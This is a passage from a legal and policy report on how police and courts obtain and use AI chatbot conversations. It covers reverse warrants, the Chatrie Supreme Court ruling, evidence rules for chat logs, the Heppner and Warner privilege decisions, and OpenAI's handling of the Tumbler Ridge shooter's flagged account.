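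It is unclear how easily OpenAI could run such a search. Pfefferkorn asks whether it can find a specific prompt across all accounts, how far back, and at what cost. In the copyright case, OpenAI offered to search 20 million conversations for the publishers' work, so it can evidently search a large sample by content. Misuse monitoring may also make some of these demands easier to answer. If software has already labelled conversations about a type of crime, police could ask for the accounts with that label, and the company would not have to search every chat again.

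OpenAI's government data policy (2026) requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the account or accounts. The Hoehner warrant arguably did so by describing text that only one account was likely to contain. A request for everyone who asked about garage doors would not meet this requirement, so OpenAI could reject it. But the policy does not bind a judge, who could order OpenAI to comply if the warrant is lawful.

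### Chatrie v. United States

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone locations decided on 29 June, the US Supreme Court came closer to settling when a reverse warrant is lawful. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019 and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and video showed him apparently talking on a mobile phone before he went in. With no other leads, police obtained a geofence warrant, which demands a company's records of which phones were in a given area at a given time. According to *Chatrie*, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

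The warrant concerned Location History, a Google service that users could turn on. It recorded where a phone was about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. Police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, and Google supplied the data in three steps:

| Step | What Google gave the police | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anonymised locations inside the circle, from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
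| 2 | Anonymised locations inside and outside the circle, from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. Federal prosecutors charged him, and he asked the courts to exclude the location evidence. The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of three appeal judges then ruled two to one that no search had taken place. The full appeals court reheard the case and split seven to seven on that question.

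The Supreme Court held 6–3 that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices and based her opinion on *Carpenter*, the 2018 decision about records of the phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court ruled in *Carpenter* that obtaining seven days of those records was a search, because they give a detailed picture of a person's life and nobody can use a mobile phone without creating them. It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

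Kagan found the case for protecting Location History at least as strong as the case for protecting the records in *Carpenter*. Location History recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the *Carpenter* records, and could estimate which floor of a building someone was on. The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little, but Kagan replied that one visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment has never required an intrusion to reach a certain size. Police could also choose the two hours that interested them most from a record of someone's whole life, so the short period did little to limit their power.

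The government's other main argument was the third-party doctrine. It argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his movements, since only about a third of Google's account holders had turned Location History on. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly urged people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. She also wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Almost everything on a smartphone requires the user to choose an app or feature, and most of those send data to a company. If each choice counted as giving up privacy, *Carpenter* would protect people who merely switched on their phones, but very little of what they did with them.

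Kagan also wrote that Location History belongs to the user more than phone-mast records do. People consulted it to remember a restaurant or check how far they had walked, and they could edit it. She compared it to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. This passage is the most useful for extending the ruling to chatbots, because it concerns who a record belongs to in ordinary life and does not depend on location.

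Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote for different reasons. He would abandon tests based on expectations of privacy and ask whether police searched someone's "papers" or "effects", as the Fourth Amendment puts it. He thought Location History was Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access. In his view, the government searched it twice, first when it made Google look through the data and again when police examined the results. On that reasoning, Márquez was right to worry about people whose records a company checks but never hands over.

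Justice Samuel Alito dissented, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joining parts of his opinion. He thought Chatrie had given Google his location much as a customer gives a bank financial details, and that *Carpenter* was meant to be a narrow exception. He also objected that the ruling was pointless because Google had moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and could no longer answer these warrants, and because Chatrie would almost certainly lose anyway under the good-faith rule. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that Chatrie is unlikely to benefit but notes that many other apps still collect users' locations.

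Alito's most important question for chatbots was how far protection would extend, including whether police would now need a warrant for Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He said these "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine", but warned that the majority's reasoning might eventually protect them all.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and therefore whether the search was lawful. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that had split, must now consider whether step one amounted to a general warrant and whether police had too much freedom to choose the users at steps two and three. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found the last two steps unlawful. She pointed out that police first wanted more data on all 19 people and settled for nine only because Google insisted. The Fifth Circuit went further in a 2024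 ruling, quoted by EFF, that geofence warrants are "categorically prohibited". The Supreme Court did not say whether that is right, so it is still unclear whether any reverse warrant, even a carefully staged one, can be valid.

### How far the reasoning reaches chat logs

The holding covers location data from mobile phones, so applying it to chat logs means relying on the Court's reasons, most of which fit well. A chat history can directly reveal an illness or a failing marriage, while a location record only hints at them. Users return to old chats, continue them and delete them, much as they do with documents, and using chatbots is an ordinary part of owning a phone. *Seymour* adds some support, since the Colorado majority thought the contents of searches often reveal more about private life than bank or telephone records do.

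A government lawyer's best answer would be that people do share their prompts. Kagan reasoned that people who used Location History had not really shared it, because they did not want another company to look at it or use it. Someone who writes to ChatGPT does want OpenAI's system to use the message, to get a reply. As the recipient, OpenAI resembles the bank in the 1976 case that Alito relied on, which is still good law.

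This argument is weaker than it looks. Location History users also wanted services from Google, such as traffic updates and restaurant suggestions, that required its system to use their movements. A person can want software to process a message without wanting an employee or a police officer to read it. The five-justice majority was also unwilling to treat using an app as consent to disclosure. On balance, *Chatrie* makes it more likely than not that courts will protect the contents of a chat account, though a judge who disagrees could reasonably use the point about the recipient to distinguish the case.

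Lawyers who advise technology companies are similarly cautious. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* says courts are more likely to protect material that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities, but calls this a forecast, not present law. The firm filed a brief in *Chatrie* supporting neither side. According to NC Criminal Law, the decision casts serious doubt on applying the third-party doctrine to digital information, including search terms. That makes the three Pennsylvania justices' view harder to defend, since they relied on internet use being voluntary and Kagan rejected a very similar argument six months later.

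Records that a provider makes about its users are a harder case. A user may think of a chat as their own, but they never see the score that monitoring software gave it and can't edit or delete that score. The score looks more like a bank's internal note about a customer. However, *Carpenter* protected phone-mast records that customers never saw, so a court might still protect a score that reveals what someone was writing about.

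Protection would also help defendants less than it appears to. Police already obtain warrants for most chat contents, so the dispute will often be about whether the warrant was valid. In *Seymour* and at the trial level in *Chatrie*, judges assumed or found that a reverse warrant was defective but still admitted the evidence because police had acted in good faith. Officers who use the first broad reverse warrants for prompts will be able to argue that no court had ruled such warrants invalid, so a ruling against one would mainly help people whom police investigate later.

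### The Stored Communications Act after Chatrie

The constitutional question matters more if the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots, which fit imperfectly into the 1986 statute's two categories of service. Without the Act's warrant rule, police could try to get prompts with a subpoena. If *Chatrie* covers prompts, the Fourth Amendment would prevent this. It would also give defendants an argument for excluding the evidence, which they do not have when police violate only the Act.

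ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that *Chatrie* restricts the police and not online companies. The Fourth Amendment would therefore not stop a company outside the Act from volunteering chats, even without an emergency, unless the company was acting as the government's agent.

The companies behave as if the Act applies, though a court could disagree. OpenAI's policy promises to honour preservation requests "consistent with" section 2703(f) of the Act, and Anthropic's report cites the same section as an example. In *Kurtz*, Todd faced a related question about Google searches. She thought the police's request appeared to fall under a Pennsylvania statute with a similar warrant requirement for the contents of stored communications. Only outside groups had raised the point, and she declined to settle it because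 police had a warrant anyway.

*Chatrie* may also change what police need to obtain some data that the Act protects less. ZwillGen warns that a section 2703(d) order, which requires less than probable cause, may no longer be enough for account records as sensitive as location data. For a chatbot, the most likely example is a long log of network addresses, which can suggest when someone was at home, at work or abroad. A name and a payment method are much less likely to be considered that sensitive.

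### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The EU is also changing its rules on cross-border demands. Its e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must issue or approve an order for content, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Prosecutors can approve orders for basic subscriber details themselves.

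Chatbots fit the Regulation's categories about as awkwardly as they fit the American ones. Besides telecoms and internet infrastructure, the Regulation covers online services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. Chatbot users are usually talking to software rather than to each other. A provider could argue that storage isn't a defining part of a chatbot because the saved history is a convenience and the answers are the real service. A prosecutor could respond that users rely on the history to continue earlier work.

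If the Regulation does cover ChatGPT, OpenAI will have to handle many European demands differently. Its Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Under the policy that took effect in January 2026, authorities outside Ireland must go through diplomatic or other government channels to obtain data under Irish law. Under the Regulation, an Italian prosecutor with a valid order for chat contents could send it directly to OpenAI's representative in the EU. Such orders may also cover data that American providers hold in the United States, and ZwillGen expects disputes over whether a user's consent allows a company to give that data to foreign police.

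## 2026: disputes over authorship, meaning and legal privilege

With a valid warrant, prosecutors can obtain a conversation, but the trial judge decides whether a jury will see it. The judge must consider whether the log is genuine, whether the rule against hearsay excludes it, and whether it would mislead jurors more than help them. A defendant who asked a chatbot about their own legal position may also claim privilege, a right to withhold certain confidential material from the other side.

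### Authentication and shared accounts

A party that offers a log in a US federal court must first authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party claims. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The trial judge doesn't have to be convinced that the log is genuine, and the defence can still tell the jury that it is fake.

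The provider's copy of a conversation is usually the easiest to authenticate. Someone familiar with the company's records can certify in writing how its system made and stored them, often without coming to court. A log from a model running on the suspect's own computer is harder to authenticate. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* recovered prompt histories from plain-text files, which anyone with access to the computer could open and change. Investigators can record everyone who handles the file and compare hashes to show that nobody altered it after they copied the disk. These steps can't rule out an edit made before the disk was copied, so an examiner would also want to compare the file with other traces on the machine.

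A genuine log may still be incomplete. A screenshot shows only what fitted on the screen, and an account export leaves out chats the user has deleted. The provider's copy could supply the missing messages if investigators obtain it before the company erases it.

Proving who typed the words is often harder. Families share accounts and tablets, and people leave browsers logged in. The provider can certify that a message came from an account, but not who typed it. The same problem affected the searches on the Anthony family's computer. Prosecutors therefore rely on circumstantial evidence, such as who knew the passcode, where the phone was, and whether the messages mention things only the defendant knew. Rinderknecht's recording of his screen during his 911 calls is unusually good evidence of this kind.

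The messages on either side of an incriminating question can also help show who typed it. If someone asks ChatGPT to improve the defendant's CV at 2:10 and asks about disposing of a body at 2:14, the defendant probably typed both. The inference is weaker if the gap is several hours and a flatmate uses the same laptop.

### Melissa Sims and fabricated messages

Melissa Sims, a Florida nurse, went to jail over a text message that she says her former boyfriend made with AI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1379*, he produced the message as evidence that she had broken a court order not to contact him. News reports collected in the database differ on whether she spent 24 hours or two days in jail, and one reports that police arrested her twice. A jury later cleared her in the domestic violence case.

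The database lists the use of AI as an allegation and does not identify a tool. The verdict doesn't settle the question, because jurors can acquit without deciding who wrote a message. A forger also wouldn't have needed AI, since an ordinary image editor can produce a convincing screenshot of a text.

Sims's main complaint is that nobody verified the message before she was jailed. Rule 901 and its state equivalents could not have prevented this, because they govern what a jury sees at trial, and police can arrest someone long before then. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment that the government later dropped. As with Sims's message, nobody has established that AI made the recordings. In both cases, checking early where the material came from would have been more useful than a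 strict rule at trial.

A screenshot of a chatbot conversation is as easy to fake as a text message, but it may be easier to check. A real ChatGPT conversation should have left a copy in the account or on OpenAI's servers. If no copy can be found in either place, and a deleted chat would still be within OpenAI's 30-day deletion period, the screenshot is probably false. After that period, a missing copy proves much less. Someone wrongly accused over a screenshot therefore has good reason to export their account history quickly and ask that OpenAI preserve its records.

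Furman's committee has drafted a rule for AI fabrications, Rule 901(c), but has not adopted it. A party who says an item is fake would have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Brinsa reports that the committee's adviser, law professor Daniel Capra, has suggested signs that could support a challenge. They include inconsistent time stamps and a missing original file, and many screenshots would show at least one of these signs.

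The draft covers text as well as pictures and sound, but it applies only to fabrications made with generative AI. A chat forged in an image editor would only have to meet the ordinary low standard, although it could do the same harm. A defendant may not be able to tell which tool the forger used.

The committee sees little urgency. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, only 15 of 931 judges had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That number is a poor guide to forged chats because the survey covered only photographs, video and audio, and fakes that nobody noticed would also be missing from it. The survey was also limited to federal judges, while a case like Sims's would normally go to a state court.

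Better detection software may not help much. Brinsa reports that at the committee's meeting on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. A forged ten-word message contains even less for a detector to analyse than an image does, so courts will have to rely mainly on where the file came from.

Defence lawyers can't simply tell jurors that any screenshot might be fake. Furman's report cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court agreed that a judge could exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

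### Hearsay and the assistant's replies

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules do not count a defendant's own statements as hearsay when the prosecution offers them. If Schaefer had gone to trial in federal court, prosecutors could have used his question about whether anyone could know it was him. Many prompts are also questions or commands that assert nothing, so the hearsay rule may not apply to them.

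A defendant who told ChatGPT "I swear I wasn't there", by contrast, generally can't offer that message to prove it, because people could otherwise create favourable evidence for themselves and avoid cross-examination. One exception covers statements about what a person was feeling or intending at the time. In an American court, prosecutors could use it for questions like Aurora Tila's, which recorded a victim's fear. They normally couldn't use it to offer her account of something the defendant had done the day before as proof that he did it.

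Furman writes that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to an AI assistant's replies, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. This matters little in most trials, because prosecutors offer the replies to show what the user read, whether or not the replies were correct. For example, jurors need to see ChatGPT's warning to understand Abugharbieh's alleged reply, "How would they find out", even if they don't trust ChatGPT's judgement about danger.

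The accuracy of a chatbot's answer matters when a party wants the jury to believe it. For example, a prosecutor might ask a chatbot how quickly a cigarette can ignite dry brush and offer the reply as proof. A human witness who gave that opinion would have to qualify as an expert under Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. Rule 702 does not clearly apply if the prosecutor offers the printout alone, or through an employee who only typed in the question.

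Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. Except in unusual circumstances, the current draft would require the party offering the evidence to bring an expert to explain how the system produced it. The party would also have to give reasonable notice.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, on machine-generated evidence, has stalled. Public comment ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal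 cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but chose to study it further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Even if the rule took effect, it would not cover most chat logs, because prosecutors use them as a record of what the defendant wrote and not as expert opinion. The rule could matter a great deal for misuse monitoring, however. If a provider's software gave a conversation a high score for violent intent, a prosecutor might want to show the jury that score, which resembles an expert's opinion about what the user meant. Under the draft's explanatory note, the judge would consider whether independent evaluators had tested the system, whether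 anyone could reproduce the result, and how much the defence had learned about the system's workings. A provider that keeps its classifiers secret to stop people evading them would struggle to meet those conditions.

Until the rules change, a party can authenticate a system's output under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that the system produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a call to abolish that provision and a warning in a committee memo that doing so could affect "simple machine-generated evidence". The time stamps in a chat log are such evidence, and in several of the murder cases a question was valuable as evidence because of when it was asked.

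### When a question shows intent

Almost any question to an AI assistant about a crime like the one charged is relevant, because relevant evidence only has to make an important fact slightly more or less likely. Under the stricter test in Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, *substantially* outweighs its probative value, which is how much it helps to prove an important fact. If the danger and the probative value are close, the evidence is admitted.

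Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it could lead jurors to convict for the wrong reason. Evidence that Rinderknecht burned a Bible might make a religious juror dislike him without making it much more likely that he started a fire. A separate rule forbids using a person's other acts to show that they have a bad character and acted accordingly, though prosecutors may use those acts to prove motive, intent or knowledge. An old, angry conversation can be evidence of both motive and character, so the judge may have to tell jurors to consider it only as evidence of motive.

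A question's probative value depends on how likely an innocent person in the defendant's position would be to ask it. Many people, including crime novelists and documentary viewers, ask how long a body takes to decompose, but far fewer ask whether a particular neighbour's camera covers the back gate. A question is stronger evidence of intent if it was asked before the crime, matches an unusual detail of it, and led to a purchase or a journey. Questions asked after the crime may come from guilt or from fear of a false accusation.

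Fiction is an especially difficult explanation to assess because chatbots refuse some requests, and people may pretend to be writing a story to get an answer. A judge can't assume that a mention of a novel is honest, or that it is a trick. Chapters drafted over several months would support the innocent explanation, while a user's failure to mention the plot again after getting the answer would weaken it.

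Suppose a man dies of antifreeze poisoning in April and police charge his wife. On 2 March, she had told ChatGPT that her dog had been licking a green puddle under the car, and ChatGPT had warned her that it might be antifreeze. A minute later she asked, "How long would it take to kill him?" Her next message asked for an emergency vet that was open on a Sunday. A vet's bill from that evening would confirm that "him" was the dog. Prosecutors offer only the question, which looks like planning when read by itself.

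With the other messages restored, the line is almost worthless as evidence of planning. Prosecutors could still argue that it shows she knew antifreeze was poisonous, but many people know that, and jurors might find it hard to forget the words "kill him". A judge would have a good reason to exclude it.

The log might also contain a message from 28 March asking whether a hospital would test a dead man for antifreeze. The dog would not explain that question, and the earlier conversation would now suggest where the defendant got the idea, so restoring the context can hurt her case as easily as help it.

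Rule 106 deals with selective quotation. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury hear, at the same time, any other part that fairness requires. Since December 2023, it can do so even over a hearsay objection. The wife's lawyer could therefore make prosecutors present the messages about the dog along with the line they quote. But the lawyer has to find those messages first, which is a large task in a record as long as Ikner's.

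### Bradley Heppner's chats with Claude

Heppner's lawyers wanted to keep prosecutors from reading his conversations with Claude. A grand jury indicted him in October 2025, and prosecutors accuse him of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. When FBI agents arrested him, they searched his home and seized documents and devices that held about 31 records of the conversations. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, Heppner had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. Some of what he typed came from his lawyers, and he later shared the results with them, but they had not told him to use Claude.

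Heppner relied on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and on work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). He ruled from the bench in Manhattan on 10 February and published his reasons a week later, saying that the question appeared to be new nationwide.

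Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought that alone defeated the claim of attorney-client privilege. He also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts, trained its models on them and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He regarded Heppner's purpose as a closer question. Heppner wanted to discuss the results with his lawyers, but for Rakoff the issue was whether he had sought legal advice from Claude itself, which tells users it can't give any. Sending the documents to his lawyers later did not make them privileged.

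The finding on confidentiality matters most because the same thoughts might well have been privileged if Heppner had written them on paper for his lawyer. Rakoff said the conversations were different because Heppner had first shared his thoughts with Claude. In support, Rakoff cited Stein's January ruling in the copyright case, which relied on users having shared their chats voluntarily. That ruling was about handing over millions of other people's chats in a civil dispute, but it helped prosecutors read Heppner's preparations for trial.

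That part of the reasoning is open to question. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends the result but accepts that cloud services have similar terms and that courts have not found that those terms destroy confidentiality. A client who emails a lawyer through Gmail does not normally lose the privilege just because Google's servers hold the message. Rakoff also wrote before *Chatrie*, which concerns police searches, not privilege. *Chatrie* does not overrule him, but it makes an argument from voluntary sharing less persuasive.

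On work product, Rakoff followed appeals court decisions that protect material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". Heppner's lawyers conceded that he had acted on his own and that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he made them. Rakoff said that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs.

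Lawyers quickly based practical advice on that remark. Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* recommends that a lawyer direct any use of AI for legal strategy, that someone document the instruction, and that businesses choose services with confidentiality agreements. This advice doesn't help a person who asks a chatbot whether they need a lawyer.

Even if a defendant loses a privilege claim, the judge could still exclude the conversations at trial, as Barclay Damon's law firm podcast, *Cyber Sip*, points out. But prosecutors would have read them by then, and could have used them to prepare for the defence's arguments.

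### Sohyon Warner's use of ChatGPT

On the same day as Rakoff's oral ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT from disclosure. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing her former employer for discrimination. The defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case, and argued that she had given up any protection for that work by using ChatGPT.

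In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Patti (2026) refused the companies' demand mainly because they had filed their motion on 23 December, after the 5 December deadline for gathering evidence. He also gave alternative reasons. The federal civil rules protect documents that a party or its representative prepares for litigation, so Warner could claim work-product protection herself. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", and that a person loses the protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands.

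The rulings differ partly because different rules applied. Warner represented herself in a civil case, and the civil rule expressly covers a party's own preparations. Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges, and the appeals court whose decisions bound Rakoff had tied the protection to lawyers' work. A court could follow both rulings, and Above the Law, a legal news site, similarly argued that they are not necessarily inconsistent.

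Rakoff and Patti describe chatbots in conflicting ways. Rakoff treated typing into Claude as telling a third party, while Patti compared ChatGPT to other software people use for drafting. Rakoff also rejected *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil case in which his own court had protected a litigant's own preparations. If a represented party in a civil case used ChatGPT without a lawyer's instruction, a judge who followed Rakoff's view of *Shih* might order disclosure, while one who followed Patti's reasoning probably would not.

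In *Morgan v. V2X* (March 2026), described by Langan and colleagues, a federal court in Colorado agreed with Patti. It protected another self-represented plaintiff's AI-assisted work, but ordered him to name the tool so that V2X could check whether its confidential documents were safe. The court thought an opponent was very unlikely to obtain what he had typed "absent some legal process to compel it", but in a criminal case the opponent is the government, which can get a warrant.

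### The argument for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the law to go further. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats, he called for an "AI privilege" and said talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. People already ask chatbots for help with legal and medical problems, and they may withhold important details if they expect a prosecutor to read them.

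Federal courts can recognise new privileges. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument and recognised a privilege for psychotherapy because patients would not speak freely without it. There is also an argument from fairness, since a wealthy suspect can explore a possible defence in a privileged meeting with a lawyer, while someone who can't afford a lawyer may have only a chatbot to ask. Warner's case gives such people some protection once they are preparing for litigation, but none for an ordinary conversation about their health or marriage.

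Altman's proposal would also benefit OpenAI, since a broad privilege could make it harder for legal opponents like The New York Times to obtain its logs. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask whose interests a particular version would protect. A privilege normally belongs to the client or patient, who can waive it, not to the professional.

The main reply comes from the legal scholar Ira Robbins, whose essay *Against an AI Privilege* Rakoff quoted. Robbins argues that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A chatbot has no licence that it could lose for betraying a user, and its provider does not owe each user a lawyer's duty of loyalty. This is a strong objection to treating a chatbot as a lawyer but a weaker one to protecting the user's words,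 because Congress could impose duties of confidentiality on providers and attach a limited privilege to conversations in which people seek legal or medical help.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that makes AI for courts, propose protecting some conversations without creating a new privilege. In an April 2026 article that Langan and colleagues discuss, they argue that *Heppner* wrongly treated Claude as a person in the conversation. They would ask whether the information was already privileged and, if so, whether using the software created the risks of telling another person, such as that person choosing to repeat it, which they argue Claude can't do.

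Langan and colleagues respond that a model trained on users' prompts might later reproduce a distinctive passage from those prompts for someone else. They call the risk theoretical, and a provider could remove it by not training on the conversation. Misuse monitoring is a more direct problem for McCormack and Klapper's argument. Even if Claude cannot choose to reveal a secret, Anthropic's employees can read a flagged conversation, and the company can decide to disclose it where the law allows.

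A privilege modelled on the one for lawyers would not necessarily stop providers from looking for threats. Lawyers' clients get no protection when they seek help with a future crime, so an AI privilege might not cover the question Abugharbieh allegedly asked about a garbage bag. It would probably cover Schaefer's questions about cars he had already damaged, because a client can safely ask a lawyer questions of that kind. Telling the two apart would require a person to read the conversation or software to classify it, and the law would have to specify that this review did not itself destroy the privilege.

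## February to April 2026: the Tumbler Ridge shooting and new rules for reporting users

OpenAI employs people to read flagged conversations and distinguish violent talk from plans for violence. In June 2025 they reviewed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, banned it, and did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI has since described a looser test for reporting users to the police on its own initiative, and it faces dozens of lawsuits over what its staff knew.

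### What OpenAI told users in August 2025

About two months after the ban, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post mainly about users in mental distress that also described its practice for reporting users. When its systems detected someone planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". It did not refer self-harm cases, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

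There is also a practical reason to keep the police out of self-harm cases. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on social media companies that used software to look for suicide risk. That research found that the alerts could lead to confrontations with police or to people being hospitalized unnecessarily and against their will. But some people are a danger to others as well as to themselves, and a reviewer who sees only the risk of self-harm will not call the police.

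Many users thought even this limited policy went too far. Al-Sibai reported in the technology site Futurism that people were "incensed" to learn that OpenAI scanned their chats and might report them. Six months later, the company faced complaints that it had not gone far enough.

### From the ban to the attack

Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). An automated system flagged her messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do.

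Accounts of that debate conflict. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert* (2026) reports that the group decided not to alert the authorities, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. People suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The British Columbia government alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leadership refused. No court has yet established whether two employees failed to persuade the rest of a group of twelve or executives overruled their own safety team.

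OpenAI says the account did not meet its test for contacting the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that a human reviewer had considered both whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. According to O'Leary, staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what they could see at the time. OpenAI closed the account and took no further step outside the company.

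Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who came back missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. That suggests something in the account linked it to her.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

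OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, a police spokesman confirmed to The Canadian Press in a report carried by CKOM. The British Columbia government has complained about how the company did this. In a statement reported by Global News, the province said one of its representatives met OpenAI on 11 February to discuss a possible Canadian office, in a meeting arranged weeks earlier. The next day OpenAI asked for a contact at the RCMP, and a provincial official put it in touch. According to the province, OpenAI never told anyone in the government that it might have evidence about the shootings. The statement does not establish whether the people at the meeting knew about the account, and OpenAI did reach the police soon afterwards. It later gave them the second account as well.

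### The letter to Evan Solomon

The public learned of the June 2025 debate from the Journal, ten days after the shooting. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's senior safety team to Ottawa, the Star Tribune reported. The meeting took place on 24 February, and CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* reported that ministers were unhappy with it. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a clear legal threshold for reporting, which he thought would also protect companies from privacy complaints. The federal government has since worked on legislation.

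Two days later, O'Leary wrote to Solomon that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are to signs of violence.

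The change makes sense because a chat shows only part of a person's life. Someone who has already chosen a school and obtained a gun has no need to tell ChatGPT about either. If reviewers require all three details, they will mostly catch people who use the chatbot to work out the whole plan.

O’Leary did not say when the more flexible test took effect, or whether OpenAI had reviewed accounts banned under the old one. She wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and policing experts "several months ago", so at least some of the work came before the shooting. If the new test was in use by the end of 2025, a review of old bans could have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar before the attack.

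In an April letter to the town, Sam Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account". Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### The review process in the April 2026 notice

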